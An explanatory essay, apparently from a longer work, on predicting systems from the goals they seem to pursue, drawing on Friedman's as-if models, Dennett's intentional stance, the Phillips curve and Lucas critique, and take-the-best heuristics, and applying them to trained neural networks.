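# As-if rationality and the intentional stance: predicting trained networks from the goals they seem to pursue

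## Friedman's as-if models and Dennett's intentional stance

As-if rationality is the practice of predicting what a system will do by assuming that it picks the best available means to some goal, whether or not anything inside it works that way. Economists apply it to firms, biologists to animals, and chess players to the programs they play against. Many people now apply it to trained neural networks. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts using data, rather than on rules written by hand. Someone who says that such a network "wants to win" or "is trying to please the user" is predicting how it will behave, including in situations nobody has tried yet. Anyone deciding whether the network is safe to use has to judge how far to trust the prediction in those situations.

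Two well-known defences of predicting a system from the goals it seems to pursue are older than modern networks. The economist Milton Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defended models that treat firms as maximizers on the ground that the models predict well. Such as-if models treat a system as if it maximized something, without claiming that it computes the maximum. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, defended the intentional stance on much the same ground. Taking this stance toward a machine or an animal means predicting its behaviour by assigning it the beliefs and desires it ought to have and assuming that it acts rationally on them. Both defences therefore depend on the accuracy of the predictions.

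### Friedman: judge the model by what it predicts

Friedman argued that the purpose of a theory is to predict correctly what follows from a change in circumstances, and that economists should judge it by those predictions, for the class of phenomena it sets out to explain. He was answering critics who called orthodox economics unrealistic because businessmen do not consult schedules of marginal cost and marginal revenue (the cost of one more unit and the income from it) before they set a price. He thought this objection was irrelevant. In his view, a theory's assumptions are always false as descriptions, because a theory that explains much with little has to leave out nearly everything.

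Friedman's example from physics makes the point more clearly than his slogans. A body in a vacuum falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32, so it falls 64 feet in two seconds. The formula is very nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, but it is wildly wrong for a feather dropped through the same air. It is also less accurate for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet than for one dropped from the roof. The air is thinner at that height, and so closer to a vacuum, but the ball reaches its top speed well before it lands. Measuring air pressure is therefore not enough to establish where the formula works, and we have to find that out by trial. Friedman counts the list of circumstances in which a hypothesis works as an essential part of the hypothesis, and the part most likely to need revision, so by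 his own standard an as-if model with no stated scope is unfinished.

Friedman then supposes that leaves are positioned around a tree as if each one deliberately sought all the sunlight it could get, given its neighbours, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any free spot. If so, leaves should be denser on the south side of a tree, but the difference should be smaller or absent on the northern slope of a hill or where something shades the south side. These predictions fit experience. Leaves do not deliberate or move about, but the hypothesis requires only that their density be the same as if they did.

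Friedman applies the argument to people with the example of an expert billiard player, taken from an earlier paper he wrote with Leonard Savage. One could predict the expert's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the best directions of travel, judges the angles exactly by eye and calculates almost instantly. Nobody believes that he does this, but we can be confident in the predictions because a player who could not somehow reach roughly the same result would not be an expert.

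Friedman applies the same reasoning to firms and adds a mechanism. Over a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they sought to maximize their expected returns and had full knowledge of costs and demand. Their decisions may actually come from habit, chance or anything else. A firm whose decisions happen to match a maximizer's prospers and gains resources to expand, while one whose decisions don't match loses resources and survives only with continued outside funding. The surviving firms therefore look like maximizers. This selection argument applies to neural networks more directly than anything else in Friedman's essay.

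Friedman ranked the selection argument below another kind of evidence, the countless applications in which nothing had contradicted the maximizing hypothesis. He conceded that this record is extremely hard to document, and he did not document it, so the support he presents is mostly the selection argument. But survival shows only that a firm's habits suited the conditions in which it survived, such as twenty years of cheap credit. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the related objection that anyone who applies a model to new conditions has good reason to inspect its assumptions. The history of the Phillips curve, discussed later, gives this objection some support. Scholars also dispute whether Friedman was as indifferent to causes as his essay makes him sound. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, reads him as a causal realist.

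### Dennett's three stances

Dennett starts with a chess player who wants to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player could take the physical stance, establishing the machine's exact physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the electrical energy from the keys through the circuits to the printed move. This would work in principle but take longer than a lifetime. The design stance ignores the materials and predicts from what each part is for, assuming that each part does its job. Almost anyone can predict an alarm clock this way without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if the clock is filled with liquid helium. Dennett judged that by 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. A human opponent could do better by taking the intentional stance and asking which move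 would be the most rational.

The steps by which that stance yields a prediction appear in a later paper by Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*:

1. Decide to treat the object as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. As a rule of thumb, give it every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have. For people the list begins with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain.
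4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

In this recipe, the predictor works out what the system ought to believe and want from its situation, before seeing what it does. The predictor assumes perfect rationality at first and revises downward when the system falls short. The predictor can therefore anticipate behavior in cases nobody has observed. But a prediction about the chess computer assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is as good as it could be. A flaw in the program can make the prediction false, and nobody can foresee the flaw by reasoning about good chess.

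Even when the intentional stance works, it often gives only vague predictions. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering, so a player's opponent can rule out most moves but can't tell which one the player will choose. Similarly, it may be quite safe to predict that a politician will side with the unions against his party, though nobody can predict the exact words of his speech.

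An obvious worry is that the intentional stance is too easy to apply. Dennett's own example is a lectern in a lecture hall. We could say it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there. We would then predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett answers that the stance gives us no new predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same test is worth applying whenever someone attributes a goal to a network. If the goal was inferred from a behaviour and then used to "predict" that same behaviour, it adds no predictive power.

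The thermostat is a harder case, since it does respond to its surroundings. One might say that it turns the boiler off when it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett is willing to grant it half a dozen such beliefs, but he notes that they have very little content. The same device, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it concerns heat in particular. We could add an eye that can spot shivering occupants, some geography from which to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device would work in fewer other settings, and it would become more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett thinks the difference between a thermostat and a person is enormous, but still a difference of degree.

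*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that a goal description should unify behaviours that no single lower-level explanation covers. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours, but the description "it wants food" unifies them. A thermostat looks like a poor candidate by that standard, because one switch accounts for everything it does. The condition will be useful with networks, where we often don't know whether one simple internal rule covers all the behaviour that a goal was supposed to explain.

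### When a pattern is real

Dennett argues that a stockbroker would still have beliefs even if Martians knew enough physics to predict his every finger movement, particle by particle, without ever thinking of him as wanting anything. He is answering Robert Nozick's worry that the stockbroker would then have beliefs only in the eyes of observers less clever than the Martians. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss the fact that many different finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 General Motors shares, with the same effect on the market, which is true whether or not anyone notices it.

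*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the idea precise with an example. A frame has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black bars. Random noise then flips some of the dots. Sending the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. A shorter message states the rule and lists the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to number 900 positions, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes about 90 bits. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

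Noise eats into the saving, and standard information theory gives the rate. When a fraction p of the dots breaks the rule at random, saying which ones takes on average at least

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

At p = 0.25 this is about 730, so the bars are still a real pattern, if a poor one. At p = 0.5 it is the full 900 and the pattern has gone. A goal attributed to a system is meant to work like the rule about the bars, as a short statement that gets most of the behaviour right, with the errors treated as exceptions. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects that the way data scientists work complicates this reading of simple models as compressed data, and weakens the usual argument for real patterns. Compression is still useful as a working test because a model's mistakes add to the length of the description.

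Predicting a system from its apparent goals can take far less computation than predicting it from the rules that govern its parts. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each on or off, in which one rule sets each cell's next state from the number of its neighbours that are on: with two it stays as it is, with three it is on, and otherwise it is off. Mathematicians have shown that a general-purpose computer could be built from these cells, so in principle a chess-playing computer could be too, on a grid of about ten trillion cells. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the grid perfectly, but would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If the observer recognized the chess player, they could instead predict White's next move by looking for the best one, though they would sometimes be wrong.

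Dennett thinks the choice between two descriptions depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation each description requires. He imagines two people betting on the same data. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich. He then imagines the pair interpreting a woman named Ella, each with a scheme of beliefs and desires that predicts her behavior well over the long run. They disagree about whether she will kill herself. Whoever is wrong can attribute the error to noise, as the other did on other days, and there may be no deeper fact that makes one scheme the true account of her mind. This is troubling for safety analysis because two goals attributed to one network could fit a thousand ordinary cases equally well but give different predictions in the one case that matters.

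### Where the two arguments part

Dennett and Friedman are closer than their subjects suggest. Dennett lists the perfectly rational market agent with perfect information among the handy oversimplifications that people may rightly keep despite a high error rate. His earlier claim for beliefs, in 1971, was no stronger. He wrote then that calling a chess computer an intentional system means that one can predict it by ascribing beliefs to it, and leaves open whether it really has any.

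Ten years later, Dennett made the much bolder claim that being a true believer is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great variety. For Friedman, it would remain false that leaves seek the sun even if that hypothesis predicted their density perfectly. If a goal predicts a network's behaviour in every test, then on Friedman's view we have a good instrument for prediction but have learned nothing about what the network is. On Dennett's later view, we have learned that the network has the goal, in the only sense in which anything has one.

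Dennett's later view still leaves the mechanism open. He separates the claim that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour from the claim that a matching pattern inside the head, with an internal state for every belief, produces it. He considers the first claim beyond doubt for people and the second a good hypothesis that might be wrong. *Real Patterns* again uses selection to explain how behaviour could be orderly without an orderly cause of the same shape. A system can settle into a wise rule without representing it anywhere, much as the design of a bird's wing suits aerodynamics.

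### Three ways to describe one network

Friedman gives three accounts of how leaves are arranged on a tree. The first is that leaves seek sunlight. The second is that they follow a long list of rules, with one density for a tree in a level field and another for a tree on a northern slope. The third is that sunlight makes leaves grow, so more of them survive where there is more of it. Friedman preferred the third because it belongs to a more general theory that had survived more tests. A trained network can be explained in the same three ways.

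A hypothetical network turns a solar panel. It receives the brightness from one sensor on the panel's east side and one on its west side, and every minute it turns the panel slightly east, slightly west, or not at all. Its makers trained it on clear days at one site and scored it by the electricity the panel produced.

A goal-level model assigns the network a utility function, which ranks outcomes numerically, and beliefs about what each action will bring. Here the utility is electricity. A maximizer picks the action a with the highest expected value, the sum over outcomes of P(outcome | a) × U(outcome). If turning west brings 10 units with probability 0.9 and 4 units with probability 0.1, its expected value is 9.4. The model therefore predicts that the network will turn west if staying brings 9 units for certain.

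A policy-level description leaves out the goal. A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to the probabilities of its actions. One could write this policy as a table with entries such as "when the east sensor reads clearly higher, turn east 99 times in 100."

A mechanistic description covers the network's parts. For example, one internal unit might subtract the west reading from the east reading, and the sign of the result might decide the turn. Each reading might first pass through a unit that cannot go above 100, a ceiling that no reading reached in training.

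On a clear day all three models make the same prediction, but the goal-level model takes far less work to use. To predict where the panel will point at three in the afternoon, it needs only the sun's position, while the table needs several hundred sensor readings worked out in turn. If dirt halves the east sensor's reading, the goal-level model still predicts that the panel will face the sun, provided it credits the network with true beliefs. The table and the mechanism both predict that the panel will settle too far west, at the angle where the east sensor receives twice as much light as the west one. Adding a false belief about the sun's position can correct the goal-level prediction, but only after we learn about the sensor. If snow glare pushes both readings past 100, with the east one higher, the goal-level model predicts a turn to the east and the table has no entry. The mechanism predicts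 that the panel will not move, because both readings are capped at the same value and their difference is zero.

Real networks do not come with such a parts list, so researchers have to recover the mechanism piece by piece, and for large networks they have recovered only fragments. Dennett ranked physical predictions as better than design predictions, and design predictions as better than intentional ones, but the better predictions usually require more calculation than anyone can carry out.

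### Training as selection

Training begins with weights that are more or less random. The procedure runs the network on many situations, scores its outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, over and over. The range of situations it draws on, with their frequencies, is the training distribution, D; anything else is out of distribution. What training pushes up is an average,

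J(π) = the mean, over situations x drawn from D, of the score that policy π earns in x.

Training keeps what scores well, whatever goes on inside the network, much as competition keeps firms whose habits happen to be profitable. The argument is stronger here than in economics in one respect, because training can adjust the network after every batch of situations, whereas bankruptcy is slow and rare. So there is good reason to expect a well-trained network to act roughly as if it were maximizing its score when it faces situations like those in its training. The reason is weaker for rare situations, even inside D, because a case that comes up once in a million has a weight of only one millionth in the average score.

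The argument gives no support for predictions outside D. Two policies that act alike in every training situation have the same J, however differently they act elsewhere, so selecting on J cannot favour either. For example, a panel network with the ceiling at 100 and one without it score the same on clear days. Dennett put a similar limit on natural selection when he imagined creatures on a distant planet. An observer could count on them to respond suitably to at least some of the more common types of event in their environment. Market selection continues to act on firms when conditions change, so as-if maximization may return after a lag, but a network whose weights stay fixed after training gets no such correction.

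A goal may still predict a network's behavior well in new situations if the network contains a general procedure, such as a search through the consequences of its actions, that works as well there as it did in training. But a high training score does not establish that the network's mechanism includes such a procedure.

The ten cases therefore test the hypothesis that a goal-level model of a trained network should predict well on the training distribution, while its accuracy elsewhere should depend on what the network computes, which the score does not determine. It would count against the hypothesis if a goal failed to predict behavior in common training situations, or if goals kept predicting well in new conditions regardless of the mechanism. Researchers have since developed formulas for choosing between stances, as the case of a triangle in a grid world will show. In every case, researchers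 can also use the older and cruder test of changing the conditions until the rival descriptions predict different behavior, then checking which prediction was right.

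## How the Phillips curve failed when policy changed

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips fitted a curve to almost a century of British records and found that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented an American version that used price inflation instead of wage growth. They described it in a caption as a "menu of choice" between degrees of unemployment and price stability. The relation held up well through the 1960s.

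The Phillips curve is a policy-level description of a whole economy, in the sense of "policy" that applies to networks. It predicts inflation from unemployment alone. In the rival goal-level model, workers and firms pursue their own interests based on how they expect prices to change. The two models made different predictions about what would happen if a government used the curve to choose its level of unemployment.

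According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Great Inflation* (2012), officials at the US central bank and prominent economists in the 1960s generally believed that easy money could push the economy toward full employment with a tolerable amount of inflation. Historians dispute how much the Phillips curve was responsible. Forder, in *Friedman's Nobel lecture reconsidered*, argues that orthodox economists of the time did not accept Phillips's analysis and that hardly anyone used the curve to advocate inflation. If he is right, the familiar story that the curve misled the profession comes in large part from Friedman's later account. The curve failed as a predictor regardless of how many people had trusted it.

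### A prediction from what workers want

Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, predicted that the Phillips curve would break down if policymakers tried to exploit it. Edmund Phelps had reached the same conclusion in 1967, expecting the curve to shift gradually upward as people learned to anticipate inflation (Federal Reserve History, *The Great Inflation*).

Friedman imagined a central bank that aims at 3 percent unemployment in an economy whose "natural" rate is higher. By the natural rate he meant the level at which real wages (wages measured by what they buy) rise at a pace the economy can sustain. It can change because it depends on things like minimum wages and how easily people hear about vacancies. At the start, prices are stable and everyone expects them to stay that way. The bank then makes the money supply grow faster, spending rises, and firms increase output. Prices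 go up before wages do, so labour becomes cheaper for employers. When wages do rise, workers still judge them by the old prices and think their pay has improved. Employers want to hire more and people are willing to work more, so unemployment falls.

This lasts only until the workers realise they have misjudged what their wages buy. They then ask for more, labour stops being cheap, and unemployment gradually rises again even though money is still growing at the faster rate. To keep unemployment at 3 percent, the bank has to speed up money growth again. Friedman concluded that a rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment but a high rate will not. In his personal judgment, the initial effect would last two to five years and full adjustment would take a couple of decades.

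He also cited Brazil, where expectations had already affected unemployment. Brazilians had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75 percent a year. When the government got inflation down to about 45 percent, unemployment rose sharply because wages kept rising at a pace that matched the old rate. On a fixed Phillips curve, 45 percent inflation would go with very low unemployment.

### The arithmetic of expectations

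Economists usually write the corrected relation as

inflation = expected inflation − a(u − u*),

where u is unemployment, u* is its natural rate, and a measures how strongly the gap between them affects prices. Suppose that a = 0.5 and u* = 5, and that the central bank holds u at 3. Then −0.5 × (3 − 5) = 1, so inflation exceeds what people expected by one percentage point every year. What happens next depends on how people form their expectations. The table starts from stable prices and gives inflation in percent.

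| Year | Expectations never change | People expect last year's inflation | People expect last year's inflation plus last year's rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

If expectations never change, we get the original Phillips curve, and a permanent gain in employment comes with 1 percent inflation. All three columns are the same in the first year, so we could not tell which was right from one year of good predictions. If people could foresee inflation exactly, expected and actual inflation would be equal and the equation would reduce to 0 = 1, so no rate of inflation could hold unemployment at 3 percent.

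The same equation explains how inflation and unemployment can both be high. Suppose people expect inflation to match last year's, and after year 5 the bank gives up and lets unemployment rise to 7 percent. Inflation in year 6 is then 5 − 1 = 4 percent. The original curve predicts −1 percent, or falling prices.

### What happened in the 1970s

US consumer-price inflation began to climb in January 1965 and peaked at close to 15 percent in March 1980, according to Economic Historian's *The Great Inflation of the 1970s* (2024). By 1983 it was back between 0 and 5 percent. The higher inflation did not keep unemployment low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual average unemployment rate rose from 3.5 percent in 1969 to 8.5 percent in 1975, while inflation rose from about 5.5 to about 9 percent. On a fixed, downward-sloping Phillips curve, inflation would have fallen as unemployment rose.

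Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis, quoted in Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, rank Friedman's forecast among the greatest successes of macroeconomic prediction beyond the data a model was built on. That seems fair as a comparison of the two models, but the forecast was incomplete. In 1968 Friedman predicted that unemployment would return to its natural rate, not that it would rise far above it. By his 1976 Nobel lecture, he was considering whether higher inflation might go with higher average unemployment, and the San Francisco Fed's *Nobel Views on Inflation and Unemployment* describes his explanation as tentative. Oil prices also jumped during the decade, which can raise inflation and unemployment together whatever people expect. The 1970s are therefore strong evidence against a fixed curve, but weaker evidence for Friedman's account of why it moved.

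### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, turned the argument into a general one in 1976. The large forecasting models of the time had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is what a government sets (such as tax rates) along with other outside influences, e is random shocks, and θ is a list of numbers estimated from past data. Economists evaluated a new policy by changing x and keeping θ the same. Lucas objected that θ summarizes decisions people made based on their expectations, which depended on how the government was behaving. If λ describes the government's rule, the model needs θ(λ) instead of θ, and a change of rule alters both x and θ.

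One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy now. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 percent a year and depreciation of 15 percent, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit raises firms' desired capital by about seven times as much as a permanent credit of the same size. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and present for one, the ratio is about 4.5. He thought more realistic delays would lower it somewhat. A table that predicted firms' responses from the size of the credit, based on past permanent credits, would badly underestimate the response to temporary credits of the same size.

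Lucas's treatment of the Phillips curve shows that its slope can change as well as its height. A seller who sees the price of his own product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for it has grown or all prices are going up. In Lucas's model, the share of an unexpected rise that sellers treat as a real gain is

τ² / (σ² + τ²),

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the share is one half. If erratic monetary policy triples σ², the share falls to one quarter, and surprise inflation has half its former effect on output. Assuming unemployment moves in step with output, a in the earlier equation doubles to 1, and holding unemployment at 3 now takes two points of surprise inflation a year.

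A policy-level description fails when the people it describes work out again what is best for them under new rules. A goal-level model can still predict their behavior because it keeps their preferences fixed and lets their choices vary. But Lucas argued that people's responses are predictable only when they understand the new rule and the forecaster knows how they understand it. If a government changes policy without any pattern, people cannot anticipate what it will do and forecasters cannot predict how people will respond.

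He also thought that the existing models were good at short-term forecasting, and that his critique mattered only occasionally for that use. Forecasters kept revising their estimates as new data came in, and people usually adapt slowly, so the revisions kept pace with changes in behavior. But the accuracy of these forecasts gave no evidence about the effects of a new policy rule.

### Opening the hood

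Friedman's attack on the Phillips curve is somewhat hard to reconcile with his 1953 essay, which argued that economists should judge a model only by how well it predicts the things it is meant to explain. By that standard, there was little reason to criticize a curve that was predicting inflation well.

In "Why Look Under the Hood?" (1992, reprinted in his anthology *The Philosophy of Economics*, 2008), Hausman illustrates his objection to the 1953 essay with a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but a buyer can still learn something by opening the hood. If we could check everything the car will ever do, we would have no need to inspect the engine, but a test drive covers only a small sample. A mechanic's inspection helps us predict the rest, and it is most useful when we plan to use the car in new circumstances. Similarly, we want to use a theory in situations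 where we do not yet know whether its predictions are right.

Hausman concedes that some faults do not matter, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska, and that inspection matters less when a car has run for years without trouble. But he adds that studying a computer program's code can still be useful after the program has succeeded on a few inputs. In his reply to Friedman, in the same anthology, Herbert Simon held that a false assumption is tolerable when real conditions are close enough to it for the conclusions to be approximately right. By this test, the assumption of unchanging expectations was tolerable while inflation was low and steady. In a footnote to his address, Friedman likewise expected a stable curve only for periods in which average inflation had itself been stable.

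Picchio argues that Friedman's address depended on examining the realism of an assumption, which his 1953 essay had ruled out. Before the curve had broken down in the United States, Friedman asked whether workers would keep expecting stable prices while prices rose. A follower of the essay could have objected that the realism of this assumption was irrelevant.

A defender of Friedman can reply that his essay allows assumptions to supply indirect evidence about a theory. Picchio's imagined critic answers that such evidence can support a theory but never discredit it. That looks arbitrary, since an assumption that could not have counted against the theory would not support it much either. The defender can also cite Brazil and the finding, which Friedman mentioned, that estimated Phillips curves fit better once economists add the rate of price change. These are failures of prediction, so Friedman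 was not relying on plausibility alone. If Hoover is right that Friedman was a realist about causes all along, the conflict mostly disappears.

A central bank choosing its policy in 1968 could not wait for the 1970s. This weakens the easiest defence, which is that the 1970s settled the matter by prediction, as the essay requires. By Friedman's estimate, the curve might have kept looking sound for two to five years after the bank began to exploit it. During those years, the best guide to what would happen was a judgment about whether people learn.

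Friedman could use ordinary experience to guess the aims of the people whose choices produced the economic statistics. We can't do the same for the weights that produce a neural network's behaviour. The Phillips curve case therefore supports a goal-level model only where we have independent reason to think that the parts of the system pursue something.

### Which networks re-optimize

Lucas's argument applies to systems that respond to a change in incentives by choosing differently. A network with frozen weights need not do so. If the owner of the hypothetical solar panel had to pay a fee for every turn of the motor, a maximizer of the owner's profit would turn the panel less often. The network would go on as before, because its weights are fixed and its sensors carry no information about the fee. A table of its past behaviour would still be accurate, but a prediction that assumes it maximizes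 profit would wrongly expect fewer turns.

If the makers retrain the network with the fee included in its score, the old table will probably fail as the Phillips curve did. A model that assumes the network maximizes the new score should then predict better, at least in situations like those in the new training. If the makers update a product every few months, the critique applies at each update, even if it doesn't apply in between.

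Some networks can also respond to new incentives while their weights stay fixed. A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, might read in its context (the text it has in front of it) that a grader will deduct points for long answers, and then write shorter ones. Its policy, strictly speaking the full mapping from possible texts to answers, has not changed. But researchers don't have that full mapping, only summaries fitted to a limited set of texts, and a summary fitted to texts that don't mention a deduction can fail on texts that do.

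If the model writes a shorter answer, it may have re-optimized, or it may have learned only that talk of brevity tends to precede brief text. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying the penalty for length. If a longer answer would earn five points for completeness and lose one for length, an optimizer should still write it.

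## Simple heuristics against optimization models in judging which city is larger

Someone who doesn't know whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants can still guess from other facts about the two cities, such as whether each has a football team in the top league. A goal-level model assumes that they want the right answer and weigh every relevant fact optimally. The alternative is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information.

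The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators call a heuristic "fast and frugal" if it needs little time, knowledge or computation. They built on the work of Herbert Simon, who thought that people usually settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. The group's heuristics are exact enough to run as computer programs, so researchers can compare them with optimization models, both at solving a task and at predicting what people do. A heuristic can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a rule might pick the larger city very reliably even though nobody uses it.

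### Take-the-best on one pair of cities

The best-known fast-and-frugal heuristic is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, set out for questions like the one about Hamburg and Cologne:

1. If you recognize only one of the two cities, choose it. If you recognize neither, guess.
2. If you recognize both, look up the cue with the highest validity.
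3. If one city has the feature and the other, as far as you know, does not, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise go on to the next most valid cue. If the cues run out, guess.

A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs of cities it distinguishes. For example, in 87 percent of the pairs where only one German city had a top-league football team, that city was larger.

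The table gives five of the cues with their real validities. The two cities are invented.

| Cue | Validity | Aldorf | Brunnstadt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once hosted an exposition | 0.91 | no | no |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | no |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | no | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | no | no |
| University | 0.71 | no | yes |

Neither city hosted an exposition, so someone using take-the-best moves on to football, chooses Aldorf, and never considers railways or universities. A weighted sum that adds each feature's validity to a city's score favors Brunnstadt, which gets 0.78 + 0.71 = 1.49, while Aldorf gets 0.87.

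Probability theory also slightly favours Brunnstadt. The football team gives odds of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7 to 1, that Aldorf is larger. If the cues are independent, the railway and the university together give odds of about 3.5 × 2.4, or 8.7 to 1, that Brunnstadt is larger. Combining all three cues gives a probability of about 56 percent that Brunnstadt is larger. But if cities on the main railway lines also tend to have universities, multiplying the odds counts some of the same evidence twice.

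Now suppose football has a weight of 4, the railway 2 and the university 1. The weighted sum then also picks Aldorf, by 4 to 3. Whenever each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, a weighted sum makes the same choice as take-the-best in every pair. A person who stops at the first useful cue therefore chooses as if they had weighed all the evidence with steeply falling weights. We can't distinguish the two methods by choices alone, though we might by watching which facts the person looks up.

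### The competition of 1996

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that would do better than take-the-best, and tested five of their suggestions against it. The test used nine cues and the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Simulated people judged which city was larger in each of the 3,403 possible pairs. They varied in how many of the cities they recognized and how many of the facts about them they knew, from none to all in each case.

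Averaged over all these states of knowledge, take-the-best and a weighted count of each city's known features were both right 65.8 percent of the time. Multiple regression, which finds the best-fitting weights and allows for overlap between cues, scored 65.7 percent, and a plain count of features scored 65.6. Take-the-best used, on average, fewer than six of the twenty pieces of information the other methods used. Two methods that also subtracted points for missing features scored about 62 percent, because they sometimes chose a city the simulated person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition step to those two methods, they did as well as the others.

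The recognition step also meant that knowing more could make a person less accurate. In a pilot study with 26 Chicago undergraduates, the cities they recognized were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80 percent of comparisons. Someone who recognizes half the cities and knows nothing else can use recognition in about half the pairs and has to guess in the rest, for an expected accuracy of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65 percent. If they learn the names of the other cities but nothing about them, they have to guess every time, and their expected accuracy falls to 50 percent.

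The result was surprising, but regression calculated its weights from the actual populations of all 83 cities. The contest therefore measured how well each method summarized known data, not how well it predicted new data.

### Twenty environments, old data and new

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a fairer contest on twenty sets of data. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, describe sets of between 11 and 395 objects with 3 to 19 cues each, covering things like house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Each method learned its weights or its order of cues from half of the objects, and then had to judge pairs drawn from the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages:

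| Method | Cues used | Correct on known data (%) | Correct on new data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75 | 71 |
| Cues in random order, stopping at the first that separates | 2.2 | 69 | 65 |
| All cues with equal weight | 7.7 | 73 | 69 |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77 | 68 |

Regression was two points ahead of take-the-best on the data it had already seen and three points behind on new data.

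In *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, Jason Collins objects that nobody should expect a regression with 18 variables and twenty-odd observations to predict well. The Chicago data covered only 57 schools, and half of them were used for training. This is a fair objection to presenting the result as a defeat for statistics, because a careful statistician would have used fewer variables or constrained the weights. Take-the-best was also tested against stronger methods. A Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, took days of computing time and beat it by up to three points on average. The contest is still relevant, though, because people often have to judge from a few dozen cases.

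### Bias and variance

It may seem odd that a method can lose by using more of the relevant information. The explanation in Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus*, comes from statistics. Imagine fitting a method again and again to different samples of the same size. Its average squared error on new cases is

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the distance between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how widely its predictions scatter around that average from one sample to the next. Noise is randomness in the cases themselves, which no method can remove.

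Suppose the true value is 10. A flexible method, fitted separately to three samples, predicts 4, 10 and 16. Its average prediction is right, so it has no bias, but its variance is (36 + 0 + 36)/3 = 24. A rigid method, fitted to the same samples, predicts 7, 8 and 9. Its average is 2 too low, which adds 2² = 4 to its expected squared error, and its variance is about 0.7. Apart from noise, the expected squared error is about 4.7 for the rigid method and 24 for the flexible one.

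Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this with an invented temperature record whose true shape is a cubic curve. They fitted polynomials to samples of 30 noisy observations. A quadratic cannot match a cubic, whereas a polynomial of degree ten can match it exactly, yet the quadratic predicted better. The higher-degree curve bent to follow the noise in each sample. (In a later case, researchers apply the same split to the errors of reasoning models.)

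Simplicity can't be the whole reason take-the-best wins, as Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) show in *The bias bias*. They compared it with a "greedy" version that ranks each cue by its validity among only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. Both versions produce the same kind of rule with the same number of parameters, and the greedy one fits known data better. But it predicted worse than take-the-best on the German cities, as did logistic regression, a decision-tree method, a small neural network and two other learning methods at nearly every sample size. To account for how cues depend on one another, the greedy version has to estimate each later rank from fewer pairs, so chance affects the order more.

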